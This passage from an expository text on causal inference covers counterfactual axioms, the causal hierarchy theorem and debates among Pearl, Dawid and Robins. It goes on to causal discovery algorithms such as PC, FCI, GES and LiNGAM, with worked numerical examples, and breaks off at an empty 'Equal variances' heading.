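Because the mailing was random, 67% of the whole population would leave the sample untaken and get an ulcer if sent one, and 32% would go without PeptAid and stay free of ulcers if not sent one. Nobody can belong to both groups, since a person without PeptAid either gets an ulcer or does not, so only 1% of the population belongs to neither. Smith took the sample, so he is not in the first group, and if he would have had an ulcer anyway, he is not in the second either. People who take a sample when they get one and then develop an ulcer make up 14% of the population, so the probability that Smith would have had his ulcer without PeptAid is at most 1/14, or about 7%. The judge in the story rules in his favour, although the drug protects people on average.

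### Rules for counterfactuals

Neyman and Rubin treat a unit's potential outcome Y_x(u) as a basic concept, without defining it in terms of anything else. Pearl derives it from the structural equations as the solution for Y under do(X = x), where u represents the unit's disturbances.

David Galles and Pearl published axioms for such quantities in 1998. Two of them matter most:

- **Effectiveness:** if someone sets Y to y, then Y is y, whatever else they set.
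- **Composition:** if X would have been x anyway, then setting it to x as well changes nothing.

With 3 hours of tutoring, Lena would have done 9 exercises. By composition, if someone had given her 3 hours and also made her do 9 exercises, she would still have scored 85. The consistency rule, which users of potential outcomes have to assume, is a special case of composition. Under this rule, the score Lena would have had with 1 hour is the score she actually had, because she did have 1 hour. In models without loops, effectiveness and composition are complete, meaning that together with the ban on loops they imply everything that holds in all such models. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern extended the axioms to models with feedback.

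An analyst can translate a causal graph into assumptions about potential outcomes with two rules from Pearl's 1995 reply to his critics. A missing arrow means that setting one variable makes no difference to another once the other's parents are set. If no hidden common cause links two variables, their potential outcomes are independent. For the graph of smoking (X), tar (Z) and cancer (Y), the main results are

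Y_{z,x} = Y_z (smoking affects cancer only through tar)

Z_x is independent of X and Y_z together (nothing hidden links tar to smoking or cancer)

These and the other missing arrows are enough to derive the front-door formula using ordinary probability and the consistency rule, though Pearl admits that this is hard to see without the graph.

Robins showed how to translate in the other direction, rewriting any set of potential outcomes built up from parents to children as structural equations. Each variable's disturbance is the complete list of its potential outcomes, one for each combination of its parents' values, and the function picks the entry that matches the parents' actual values. In model B, for instance, a patient with U = 0 has the list "ill without the drug, well with it".

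### The causal hierarchy theorem

Models A and B predict the same result for every intervention but different answers to a counterfactual question. The two models in the previous section predicted the same observational data but different results for an intervention. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) uses these distinctions to arrange causal questions into three levels: associations, interventions and counterfactuals.

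An example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much the answers can differ. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. With a certain drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have.

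| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How many survive among patients who take the drug, and among those who do not? | 74% and 32% |
| Intervention | How many would survive if everyone took it, and if nobody did? | 25% and 40% |
| Counterfactual | Of the untreated patients who died, how many would the drug have saved? | 2% |

The drug would do badly in a randomised trial, but the doctors are using it well. About 90% of the untreated patients who survived would have died if they had taken it.

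Bareinboim and colleagues made the separation precise with the causal hierarchy theorem, which covers models with finitely many variables and no loops. For a given true model, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that agrees with the true one on all lower-level questions also agrees with it on all higher-level questions. They proved that the models for which any level collapses form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of a collapse.

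Observational data alone never determine the effects of all interventions. If variables in the true model depend on each other, a model in which a single hidden common cause drives all of them, with no arrows between them, can reproduce the same data. Experiments can determine all the counterfactuals, but only in rare cases. If Y copies X, an experiment will show that Y always equals X, so every patient must respond to treatment in the same way. But if the outcome varies at all among patients given the same treatment, the mix of response types can usually be changed without changing the result of any experiment.

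Causal inference is still possible under the theorem, which guarantees only that lower-level data, without further assumptions, can't answer every question at the higher level. Experiments do settle a few counterfactual questions, and the do-calculus gets from associations to interventions by assuming a graph.

Data cannot, in general, confirm the extra assumptions. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved that any assumption that would always let an analyst infer counterfactuals from experiments is statistically unverifiable. This holds even if the analyst knows the order of the variables in time, and the result also covers infinitely many variables.

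### Should statisticians do without counterfactuals?

Philip Dawid argued that they should in his 2000 article *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*. In his view, conclusions may depend on assumptions about how a patient's two potential outcomes are related, even though no data can test those assumptions. He appealed to what he called Jeffreys's Law, the principle that models which no observation can distinguish should lead to the same inferences. Models A and B violate it. He also thought it "fatalistic" to treat a patient's response to each treatment as fixed in advance.

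Dawid contrasted two questions about aspirin. One person has a headache and wants to know if aspirin will help, and another took aspirin, lost the headache, and wants to know if the aspirin was the reason. Suppose that in a randomised trial headaches go away in 80% of people who take aspirin and 50% of people who don't. For the first person, aspirin raises the chance of relief by 30 percentage points. For the second, the trial shows only that between 30% and 50% of people get relief with aspirin but not without it. Dividing by the 80% who get relief with aspirin gives a probability between 37.5% and 62.5% that the aspirin was responsible. If we assume that aspirin never prolongs a headache, the probability is exactly 37.5%.

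Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied that counterfactuals are shorthand for scientific predictions. Ohm's law, for example, gives what the voltage would have been at a current nobody applied, and physicists can still test the law. He proposed testing the second aspirin question by following people through several headaches, to see whether those whom aspirin seemed to help once benefit more than average the next time. More generally, he argued that any conclusion with practical consequences can be tested by them. He compared Dawid's proposal to banning division to avoid dividing by zero.

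Pearl's test could work for headaches if people respond the same way each time, an assumption he acknowledged. It cannot work for a patient who has died, and it would not help Mr Smith. A verdict in Smith's case has serious practical consequences, but no later event will show whether it was right. Dawid therefore seems correct about one-off events. But courts must still decide such cases, and the 7% bound shows that data can sometimes nearly settle them without untestable assumptions about types of people.

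### Robins and the worlds that cannot both exist

Robins used potential outcomes himself and did not object to counterfactuals as such. He objected to how much Pearl assumed about them.

One of these assumptions is that the disturbances are independent. If a disturbance is a list of potential outcomes, this means, for example, that the practice a student would do with 1 hour of tutoring is independent of the score the student would get with 3 hours of tutoring and a given amount of practice. No student can have both 1 hour and 3 hours of tutoring at once, so no experiment on these variables can check this independence. Robins's model requires independence only between potential outcomes under the same intervention, or in the same "world".

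In *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models*, Shpitser, Richardson and Robins (2020) report that with three yes-or-no variables, each of which may affect the later ones, Pearl's model has 19 free parameters and Robins's has 113. With four variables, Pearl's model has 32,423 fewer. Robins had described the two models as equivalent in his 1995 comment on Pearl's paper.

For the effects of ordinary interventions the extra assumptions are unnecessary, and everything the do-calculus can derive also holds in Robins's model. They matter when someone asks how much of an effect is direct. If Lena had had 3 hours of tutoring but still done only the 5 exercises she did with 1 hour, she would have scored 40 + 12 + 15 + 6 = 73. So 8 of the 20 points she would have gained are a direct effect of tutoring, and the other 12 come from extra practice. To find such a figure for a population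 without knowing the equations, an analyst has to combine scores from one world with practice from another. Pearl's independence assumption gives a formula for this:

Σ_p P(score | 3 hours, practice = p) × P(practice = p | 1 hour)

Such a formula can fail. Suppose one fair coin decides whether a student would practise without a tutor, and another decides whether the same student would practise with one. Students with a tutor pass exactly when they do what they would have done without one, perhaps because a change of habit unsettles them. If every student had a tutor but kept their old habits, all of them would pass, yet the formula gives 50%. No experiment that sets tutoring, practice or both would reveal the mistake, because it would also find that 50% of tutored students pass. Pearl could fairly reply that the first coin affects both practice and results, so it belongs in the graph as a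 hidden common cause, though nothing in the data would show that it was missing.

Richardson and Robins proposed an alternative in 2013, the single-world intervention graph. To represent an intervention on tutoring (X) in the earlier graph with family wealth (Z) and exam results (Y), they split the node X into two halves:

- X keeps the incoming arrow and stands for whether the family would hire a tutor.
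- x keeps the outgoing arrow and stands for the value that the school imposes.

The result becomes Y(x), the potential outcome, and the graph is now X ← Z → Y(x) ← x, with no arrow between the two halves, X and x. Conditioning on Z blocks the only path between X and Y(x), so by d-separation they are independent given Z. Rubin's school has to assume this independence, but here it can be read from the graph. An experimenter could also test it in principle, by finding out what the family would choose and then imposing something else a moment later.

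Each graph contains only one imposed value of x, so it cannot express an independence between different worlds. Balke and Pearl had earlier drawn the actual and hypothetical cases side by side, joined by their shared disturbances, in what they called a twin network. Shpitser and colleagues point out that d-separation can miss independences in a twin network, but in a single-world graph it finds all of those that Robins's model implies. They concede that twin networks address a harder problem, since they are also meant to cover relations across worlds.

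Robins's other objection is that Pearl's equations define potential outcomes for every variable, as if someone could set each of them, including a person's age or sex. Robins needs potential outcomes only for the treatments under study. Pearl answered in 1995 that people understand "if you were younger." He added that if nothing in the model affects age, no equation has to be deleted, and the effect of setting age equals the difference seen between age groups. He suggested that in a case of sex discrimination, the relevant cause is the employer's belief about the applicant's sex. An experimenter can change that belief, for example by changing the name on an application.

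Pearl's more general answer is that do(X = x) is an operation on the model. Shpitser and colleagues reply that this leaves open whether such operations yield any predictions, and how anyone could check them. Pearl's substitution works well for discrimination, but for the effect of age on a disease there is no belief to manipulate, so their question still needs an answer.

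## How can a causal graph be learned from observational data?

In the methods described so far, an analyst supplies the graph. Causal discovery means learning the graph from data. D-separation derives independences from a graph, so a natural approach is to do the reverse, by finding which variables are independent in the data and then looking for the graphs that would produce exactly that pattern. But different graphs can imply the same independences, so no such method can always identify a single graph.

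### Graphs that independence tests cannot tell apart

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, worked out exactly where the limit lies. Two DAGs imply the same independences if and only if they have

1. the same adjacencies, meaning the same pairs of variables joined by an arrow in either direction, and
2. the same unshielded colliders, meaning colliders whose two parents are not adjacent.

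DAGs that agree on both points form a Markov equivalence class.

The proof shows that independences reveal both features. If an arrow joins two variables, no set of other variables can d-separate them. If no arrow joins them, the set of all their parents d-separates them. Suppose A and B are each adjacent to C but not to each other. If C is a collider between them, no set that separates A and B can contain C, because knowing C would open the path. If C is the middle of a chain or fork, every separating set must contain it. Conversely, when two graphs agree on both features, every open path in one has an open counterpart in the other. The statistician Morten Frydenberg reached an equivalent result in the same year. Verma and Pearl note in *An Algorithm for Deciding if a Set of Observed Independencies* (1992) that his version applies only to distributions that give every combination of values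 a positive probability.

Three variables allow 25 DAGs, which fall into 11 classes:

| Adjacent pairs | DAGs | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 6 | 3, each with both directions of the arrow |
| Two | 12 | 3 with two chains and a fork, and 3 with a single collider |
| Three | 6 | 1 |

Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, counted the classes by computer for up to ten variables. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ DAGs in 1.1 × 10¹⁸ classes, so the average class has fewer than four members. More than a quarter of the classes have only one member, but only about 7% of the DAGs are alone in their class. Each of the other DAGs has at least one arrow whose direction no amount of observational data can determine. The largest class, in which every pair of variables is adjacent, has 10!, or about 3.6 million, members.

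### Two groups, one procedure

The theorem suggests finding the adjacencies first, then the unshielded colliders, then any other arrows whose direction follows from these. Verma and Pearl outlined this procedure in their 1990 paper, and in 1991 Pearl and Verma published a version called IC, for "inferred causation". Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, at Carnegie Mellon, had proposed a similar algorithm in 1990, later known by their initials as SGS. Verma and Pearl cite that algorithm and present theirs as an alternative to it, and they thank Glymour for posing the problem of when two models with hidden variables are equivalent. It seems fair to credit both groups with the algorithm and Verma and Pearl with the theorem.

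IC recovers exactly the right class of graphs if it has the correct answer to every question about independence. *On the Sample Complexity of Causal Discovery* (2021) credits this result to Verma and Pearl and to Christopher Meek, who proved in 1995 that the rules for orienting arrows are complete.

SGS and IC could handle only a few variables, because they might have to try every possible separating set for every pair. With 20 variables, there are 190 pairs and 2¹⁸ possible sets for each, or about 50 million tests. In 1991 Spirtes and Glymour published a faster version, PC, named after their first names, Peter and Clark. It starts with every pair linked and removes a link when it finds a set that separates the pair. It tries only sets of variables still linked to one of the two, starting with the empty set, then sets of one, two and so on. If no variable in the true graph has more than three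 neighbours, PC needs at most about 375,000 tests for 20 variables, and usually far fewer.

Small sets also make the tests more reliable. To test independence given ten yes-or-no variables, a program has to split the sample into 1,024 groups, many of which will be nearly empty.

### PC on a wet pavement

Take the earlier pavement example without the season, and call rain X, the sprinkler Y, wetness Z and slipperiness W. The true graph is X → Z ← Y with Z → W. PC is given only the data, and proceeds as follows:

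1. It links all six pairs.
2. It tests each pair with nothing else known. Rain and the sprinkler are independent, so it removes X–Y and records that the empty set separated them.
3. It tests the remaining pairs given one other variable. Rain and slipperiness are independent given wetness, so it removes X–W and records {Z}. For the same reason it removes Y–W. No further test removes a link, which leaves X–Z, Y–Z and Z–W.
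4. It looks for unshielded colliders. X and Y are both linked to Z but not to each other, and the set that separated them does not contain Z. So Z is a collider: X → Z ← Y.
5. It orients Z–W. An arrow from W to Z would make Z a collider between X and W too, but Z was in the set that separated those two. So the arrow must be Z → W.

PC has recovered the whole graph without an experiment or any information about which variable came first.

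Without the sprinkler, PC could not orient any arrows. The true graph would then be the chain X → Z → W, whose only independence is that of X and W given Z. PC would find the links X–Z and Z–W and conclude that Z is not a collider. But X → Z → W, X ← Z ← W and X ← Z → W all fit, so PC would leave both links undirected. Measuring the sprinkler lets PC orient the link between wetness and slipperiness, even though the sprinkler has nothing to do with how water makes a pavement slippery. Scheines thinks many statisticians missed this possibility because they knew that two correlated variables alone never reveal which causes which, and wrongly assumed the same of larger systems.

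### Hidden common causes

PC assumes that the data include every common cause of the measured variables, which is seldom realistic. Pearl and Verma's IC* and the Carnegie Mellon group's FCI ("fast causal inference") drop this assumption. In *Automated Search for Causal Relations* (2010), Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues say that FCI is similar to IC* and uses concepts based on it, but can handle more variables.

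Both algorithms draw weaker conclusions from a collider. Suppose we have measured only rain, the sprinkler and the wet pavement. Rain might wet the pavement, or some hidden factor might affect both. In *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, Scheines draws ten graphs that would produce the same independences for a pattern of this kind, and the collider doesn't cause either of the other two variables in any of them. So we learn that wetting the pavement would not cause rain, but not whether rain wets the pavement.

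Adding slipperiness to the variables makes it possible to conclude that wetness causes slipperiness. If a hidden factor U affected both, wetness would be a collider on the path rain → wet ← U → slippery, and rain and slipperiness would be dependent given wetness. In the data they are independent given wetness, which rules out such a factor. Verma and Pearl called wetness a "genuine cause" of slipperiness, as opposed to a "potential" cause, where a hidden factor could account for the dependence instead.

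The algorithms can sometimes detect a hidden cause too. Suppose each of two ponds receives fertiliser from its own farm, and unmeasured weather affects the algae in both:

fertiliser 1 → algae 1 ← weather → algae 2 ← fertiliser 2

The amounts of algae in the two ponds are correlated, but each is independent of the other farm's fertiliser. If algae in the first pond caused algae in the second, the first farm's fertiliser would be correlated with the algae in both. The same argument rules out the opposite direction. The algorithm therefore puts an arrowhead at each end of the link between the ponds, meaning that neither causes the other and something unmeasured affects both.

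However, a link in the output no longer has to be a direct connection. In the earlier voucher example, a lottery voucher affects exam scores only through hours of tutoring, while unmeasured motivation affects both hours and scores. The path voucher → hours → score is open unless we control for hours, but controlling for hours opens the path voucher → hours ← motivation → score. No measured variable can separate the voucher from the score, so the algorithm links them. Verma and Pearl called paths like the second one inducing paths, and proved that two measured variables are inseparable exactly when an inducing path connects them. They also showed that, for any given set of measured variables, the infinitely many graphs with hidden variables fall into a finite number of classes, so searching those classes is at least possible.

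### Scoring whole graphs

PC makes many separate decisions, and one mistake can cause others. If a small sample leads it to remove the link between the sprinkler and the pavement, it finds no collider and can't orient any of the remaining links. Spirtes and colleagues treat the significance level of the tests simply as a setting that guides the search. It doesn't give the error rate of the finished graph.

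A second family of methods scores each graph as a whole. In 1992 Gregory Cooper and Edward Herskovits published a Bayesian score, the probability of the data given the graph, averaged over all possible values of the conditional probabilities. If every value of an unknown probability is equally likely beforehand, a particular sequence of a yeses and b noes has probability

a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!

The score multiplies such factors, one for each variable and each combination of its parents' values.

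Suppose four of five students with tutors pass an exam and one of five without tutors passes. If the graph has no arrow between tutoring and results, each variable contributes a factor of 5! × 5! / 11!, or 1/2,772, so the score is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. With an arrow from tutoring to results, the results contribute one factor for each group, 4! × 1! / 6! = 1/30. The score is then 1/2,772 × 1/900, or about 4.0 × 10⁻⁷, which is about three times as high. If three students had passed with tutors and two without, the graph without the arrow would have scored about 1.3 times as high as the graph with it. An arrow can always make the fit closer, but the averaging penalises the extra probability it adds to the model.

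Equivalent graphs should score the same unless there is a prior reason to prefer one, but this score can rank them differently. Suppose the data cover just two students, both with tutors, and only one passes. The graph with an arrow from tutoring to results scores 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18, and the equivalent graph with the arrow reversed scores 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/24. David Heckerman, Dan Geiger and David Chickering fixed this in 1995 by deriving the prior probabilities for every graph from one shared set of imaginary cases. With one imaginary student for each combination of tutoring and result, both graphs score 1/20.

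A common approximation, for large samples, is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 ln(L) + k ln(n)

where L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the graph, k is the number of free parameters and n is the sample size. With this sign, lower is better. For the ten students, it gives 30.8 with the arrow and 32.3 without.

Finding the graph with the best score is hard, since 10¹⁸ classes are too many to check one by one. In 1996 Chickering proved that the search is NP-hard even if no variable may have more than two parents, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Verma and Pearl found that any method based on independences alone, including their own, can also need time that grows exponentially with the size of the largest group of mutually connected variables.

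Greedy equivalence search (GES), which Meek proposed in 1997, avoids scoring every possible graph. It starts from the equivalence class with no links and repeatedly adds the link that improves the score most. When no addition improves the score, it removes links in the same way until no removal improves it.

The second stage matters because a link added early can turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose tutoring raises exam scores only through practice, confidence and attendance, with all coefficients and disturbance variances equal to 1. Tutoring then has a correlation of 0.83 with the score and 0.71 with each of the three intermediate variables, each of which has a correlation of 0.78 with the score. GES therefore links tutoring directly to the score first. Once it has added the links through the intermediate variables, the direct link no longer improves the fit, and the second stage removes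 it.

In 2002 Chickering proved that one pass of each stage is enough to find the right class in the limit of unlimited data. This doesn't contradict his earlier result, because he assumed that some DAG over the measured variables matches the independences exactly, which may not be even approximately true in a real sample.

### When effects cancel

PC, FCI and GES all rely on faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel. In Scheines's example, a higher tax rate raises revenue directly but also lowers economic activity, which reduces revenue. Faithfulness fails if the two effects cancel exactly, because the tax rate and revenue are then independent even though one causes the other.

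Suppose the relationships are linear, with a direct effect of 0.6, an effect of the tax rate on activity of −0.75, and an effect of activity on revenue of 0.8. The indirect effect is −0.75 × 0.8 = −0.6, so the total is zero and the tax rate is uncorrelated with revenue. PC therefore removes the link between them. Both are still linked to activity, which was not in the set that separated them, so PC makes activity a collider:

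tax rate → activity ← revenue

The resulting graph omits the tax rate's direct effect on revenue and reverses the arrow between activity and revenue. More data would not correct these errors, because the independences match the wrong graph perfectly.

The standard defence of faithfulness is that such cancellation would have probability zero if the three coefficients came from any smooth distribution. Scheines adds that scientists in every field prefer a theory that explains a regularity by structure to one that needs finely tuned numbers. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, point out that researchers often rely on faithfulness without saying so, for example when they drop a variable from a study because its regression coefficient is near zero.

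These arguments are reasonable for systems that nobody has tuned, but weaker where something keeps a quantity steady. A thermostat turns up the heating on cold days, so the temperature indoors may be almost unrelated to the temperature outdoors, even though the cold does affect the room. The examiners in the earlier tutoring example did something similar when they moved the pass mark to keep the pass rate at 40%. Governments, engineers and living bodies all regulate things, so effects that nearly cancel out are probably not rare.

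Paul Humphreys and the statistician David Freedman attacked the whole programme in a 1996 review of *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. They argued that the causal content of its conclusions came from the assumptions, and that nobody had shown these to hold in real applications. In a 1999 article, they added that the theorems had no implications for samples of any realistic size. Scheines had already answered some of Freedman's criticisms in his *Introduction*. He called the existence of cases where the assumption fails "an awfully weak argument" against causal inference, and described the theory as an account of what follows from assumptions that scientists commonly make. That describes the theorems fairly, but it means that a user has to defend the assumptions separately in each application.

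Robins objected to using faithfulness to rule out hidden common causes. Suppose income comes before exposure to a chemical and exposure comes before disease, all three are correlated, and income is independent of disease given exposure. Faithfulness then implies that exposure causes the disease and that the two have no hidden common cause. According to Scheines, Robins believes that epidemiological data always contain unmeasured confounders, so he would rather give up faithfulness than accept this conclusion.

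### No sample is large enough to be sure

The point about realistic samples turned out to be largely right. Robins and Larry Wasserman proved it together with Scheines and Spirtes, who had helped to create the algorithms. In one of their examples, X is smoking, Y is a measure of disease, and Z is everything else that affects both, none of it measured. All three have variance 1, and

X = aZ + noise

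Y = bX + cZ + noise

The correlation between X and Y is b + ac. With a = 0.9, b = 0.72 and c = −0.8, it is exactly zero, despite the large effect of smoking. Faithfulness rules out this case but allows b = 0.73, which gives a correlation of 0.01. In a sample of 10,000 people, chance alone produces correlations of about that size, so a researcher could find no clear correlation and wrongly conclude that smoking is harmless. A sample of a million people would reveal a correlation of 0.01, but not the correlation of 0.0001 that results from b = 0.7201.

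The algorithms are therefore pointwise consistent, which means that for any one faithful distribution, the probability of error falls towards zero as the sample grows. They are not uniformly consistent, which would require some sample size that keeps the probability of error small for all faithful distributions at once. Robins and colleagues proved that no method can achieve uniform consistency when there may be hidden common causes, whether it uses independence tests, Bayesian methods or scores. They showed that an unknown time order causes the same kind of problem. With these methods, a large effect can go undetected at any sample size, whereas an effect that goes undetected in a large randomised trial is probably small.

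In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, Zhang and Spirtes (2003) replied by strengthening the faithfulness assumption. Under strong faithfulness, every partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero must exceed some threshold λ in absolute value. This restores uniform consistency for linear models without hidden common causes, even if the time order is unknown.

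### How common are near-cancellations?

The stronger assumption can't be defended on the grounds that violations have probability zero. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how much it rules out. They considered linear models with normally distributed disturbances and drew each coefficient uniformly from between −1 and 1. For three variables with an arrow between each pair, the possible coefficients fill a cube. The coefficients that produce an exact cancellation lie on a surface inside the cube. The surface has no volume, but the stronger assumption also rules out the region close to it, which does. With more variables and arrows there are more surfaces, often strongly curved, and the regions around them can fill most of the space.

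Their formulas give these minimum shares of coefficient values that violate strong faithfulness in graphs of ten variables:

| Shape of the graph | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 9% | 61% |
| Single ring of links | 37% | 99% |
| One variable affecting eight others, which all affect the tenth | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

In simulations with random ten-variable graphs averaging two neighbours per variable, about 90% of the models violated the condition at λ = 0.01 and about 70% at λ = 0.001. Reliably distinguishing a correlation of 0.01 from zero takes tens of thousands of cases.

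In these percentages, a single partial correlation that is too small counts as a violation, even though the output might then have only one wrong link. Ten variables have 45 pairs, each with 256 possible control sets, so there can be up to 11,520 partial correlations. PC tests only some of them, but counting just those between adjacent variables, with control sets of the size PC uses, lowered the percentages only slightly.

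Some of the near-zero correlations come from weak effects, which a researcher might not mind missing. When Uhler and colleagues excluded small coefficients, violations became much rarer in trees, where a correlation can be small only if some coefficient along the path is small. It made hardly any difference in the graph with eight parallel paths, where large effects can cancel in many ways. For such graphs, the number of variables has to grow more slowly than the logarithm of the sample size, so doubling the variables requires roughly squaring the number of cases. *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* (2019) calls this a real limitation for PC and other algorithms that depend on faithfulness.

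Scoring methods may avoid some of these problems. Uhler and colleagues note that one of them has guarantees without strong faithfulness, but it requires a different condition on the size of the coefficients, and they could not say how the two conditions compare.

Spirtes and Zhang replied more directly in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects* (2014). They assumed k-triangle-faithfulness, which restricts only sets of three variables all adjacent to one another, like the tax rate, activity and revenue. Roughly, it requires the association between two of them to be at least k times as strong as the direct effect between them, so that another path cannot cancel most of that effect. The tax example violates it for every positive k, because the direct effect is 0.6 but the correlation is zero. The assumption allows weak effects, because an estimator that misses one makes only a small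 error. It makes uniform consistency possible again in linear models without hidden common causes. *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) uses Uhler's approach to bound how often k-triangle-faithfulness fails, and compares the assumption with strong faithfulness.

The weaker assumption seems a clear improvement because it restricts cancellation without excluding weak effects. But a researcher still has to choose k, and data in which effects nearly cancel look just like data in which there was little effect. Outside knowledge can sometimes remove the problem entirely. Uhler and colleagues point out that if the order of the variables in time is known and there are no hidden common causes, a researcher with a linear model only has to test whether each coefficient is zero. In the tax example, a regression of revenue on both the tax rate and activity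 would find the direct effect of 0.6, even though the tax rate and revenue are uncorrelated.

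## How do assumptions about the equations reveal the direction of an arrow?

Independence tests cannot determine the direction of the arrow between two correlated variables when no others have been measured. Pearl's structural equations do not help if their functions and disturbances are unspecified, because an equation in either direction can then produce any joint distribution of the two variables. In the 2000s researchers began to restrict the equations, for instance to linear functions, and found that mild restrictions often rule out one direction.

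### Two coins and their sum

Let X and E each be +1 or −1, decided by separate fair coins, and let Y = X + E, so that X causes Y and E is the disturbance. An analyst who does not know which variable is the cause can regress each on the other and look at the residual, the part the regression leaves unexplained. Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 1 and the residual Y − X, which is E. Regressing X on Y gives a slope of 1/2 and the residual X − Y/2, which is (X − E)/2.

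| X | E | Y | Residual of Y on X | Residual of X on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Neither residual is correlated with the variable used as the predictor. This is true of every linear regression, as Janzing (2014) points out in the lecture notes *Inferring causality from passive observations*, because the line with the smallest squared errors also leaves uncorrelated residuals. Independence is a stronger requirement, and here only the correct direction meets it. In that direction the residual is E, a separate coin that is +1 or −1 equally often whatever X is. The residual from predicting X from Y is always 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and never 0 when Y is 0. An equation for X in terms of Y would therefore need a disturbance that depends on Y, which the model does not allow.

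The method fails if X and E are both normally distributed (Gaussian), because jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the wrong regression passes the test too. If we plot X against E, the four possible outcomes are the corners of a square. Y is the sum of X and E, and the wrong residual is half their difference, so apart from scale, they are the coordinates of the same points along axes turned by 45 degrees. Relative to these axes, the square stands on one corner, so the spread of the residual depends on Y. Two independent normal variables with equal variances form a round cloud, which looks the same along any pair of axes.

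In *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (2006), Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues applied this idea to any number of variables. Their model, LiNGAM, assumes linear equations without loops, no hidden common causes, and independent, continuous disturbances that are not normally distributed. (Coin tosses are not continuous, but they keep the arithmetic simple.) Under these assumptions, unlimited data determine the whole graph and every coefficient.

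The algorithm uses independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals. In a linear model every variable is a weighted sum of the disturbances, so the algorithm looks for combinations of the observed variables that are independent of one another. In the coin example it finds X and Y − X. It does not identify which combination is the disturbance of which variable, but the combination X cannot be Y's disturbance because it does not contain Y. Y's disturbance E must therefore be Y − X, which gives Y = X + E. The same reasoning works for larger models, because in a graph without loops there is only one way to match every variable with a combination that contains it.

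LiNGAM does not need faithfulness. In the earlier tax example, where a direct and an indirect effect cancelled exactly, it could recover both effects as long as the disturbances were not normally distributed. But its search for independent components can get stuck at a poor solution. *DirectLiNGAM* (Shimizu et al., 2011) replaced that search with a method that reaches the right answer in a fixed number of steps, given unlimited data that fit the model.

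Hidden common causes are a harder problem. Suppose a coin U affects both variables, with X = U + E₁ and Y = U + E₂, and neither affects the other. When Y is regressed on X, the residual is 0 half of the time if X is 0 but never 0 if X is 2 or −2, so the residual depends on X. By symmetry the opposite regression also fails, and an analyst who checks both will see that neither model fits. The algorithm would still return an answer, but Shimizu and colleagues supply separate tests that can catch some violations of this kind.

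### Curved effects

Most real effects are not perfectly linear. Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008) showed in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models* that nonlinearity usually helps reveal the direction of an arrow. They assumed that Y = f(X) + E, where the noise E is independent of X and f can be almost any smooth function.

Suppose Y = X³ + E, where E is again +1 or −1 but X can now be any number. Whatever X is, Y lies exactly 1 above or below the curve. In the opposite direction, the spread of X depends on Y. If Y is 0, X is either 1 or −1, a gap of 2. If Y is 27, X is the cube root of 26 or of 28, about 2.96 or 3.04, a gap of less than 0.1. No equation of the form X = g(Y) + noise can produce this if the noise is independent of Y. The asymmetry comes from the curve, so it also appears with normal noise.

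Their procedure fits a curve in each direction and tests whether the residuals are independent of the predictor. If only one direction passes, the procedure takes that as the causal direction. If both pass, it cannot determine the direction from the data, and if neither does, the process must be more complicated than the model. On records of the Old Faithful geyser, for example, the procedure accepted that the length of an eruption affects the wait for the next one, and rejected the reverse.

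Hoyer and colleagues also proved that reversible cases are rare. For almost any curve and noise distribution, a reverse model can exist only if the distribution of the cause belongs to a family with at most three free parameters, out of an infinite-dimensional space of distributions. If the cause and the noise are both normal, only a straight line is reversible. But allowing curves creates new exceptions. Suppose that Y = −X + E, where X and E both follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed distribution often used for extreme values. LiNGAM can orient this arrow because no straight-line equation fits in reverse. A curved equation does fit, so an analyst who allows curves can't tell which variable is the cause.

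Additive noise is itself a restrictive assumption. Go back to the coins, and suppose that an instrument records 10 to the power X + E. If X is 1, the reading is 100 or 1, and if X is −1, it is 1 or 0.01. The scatter is a hundred times as large in the first case, so the noise is not independent of X, although taking logarithms would make it so. The post-nonlinear model covers such distortions:

Y = f₂(f₁(X) + E)

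where f₂ is invertible. The program does not know the two functions, so it searches for the pair that makes the residual as nearly independent of X as possible. Zhang and Hyvärinen (2012), in *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model*, worked out every case in which both directions fit, given some smoothness conditions. There are five. One is the linear model with normal variables, and the other four need noise from particular families of distributions. If f₁ is not invertible, for instance because it is U-shaped, only one direction fits.

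With more than about seven variables, there are too many graphs to test each one this way. Zhang and Hyvärinen suggested finding the equivalence class with independence tests and then checking residuals only for the graphs in it. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) proves that any class of equations that can distinguish cause from effect in pairs of variables can also identify whole graphs.

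The additive noise model fits more real processes than LiNGAM, and the post-nonlinear model fits more still, but each also has more exceptions, where the equations fit in both directions. With Pearl's unrestricted functions, every pair of variables is an exception.

### Equal variances

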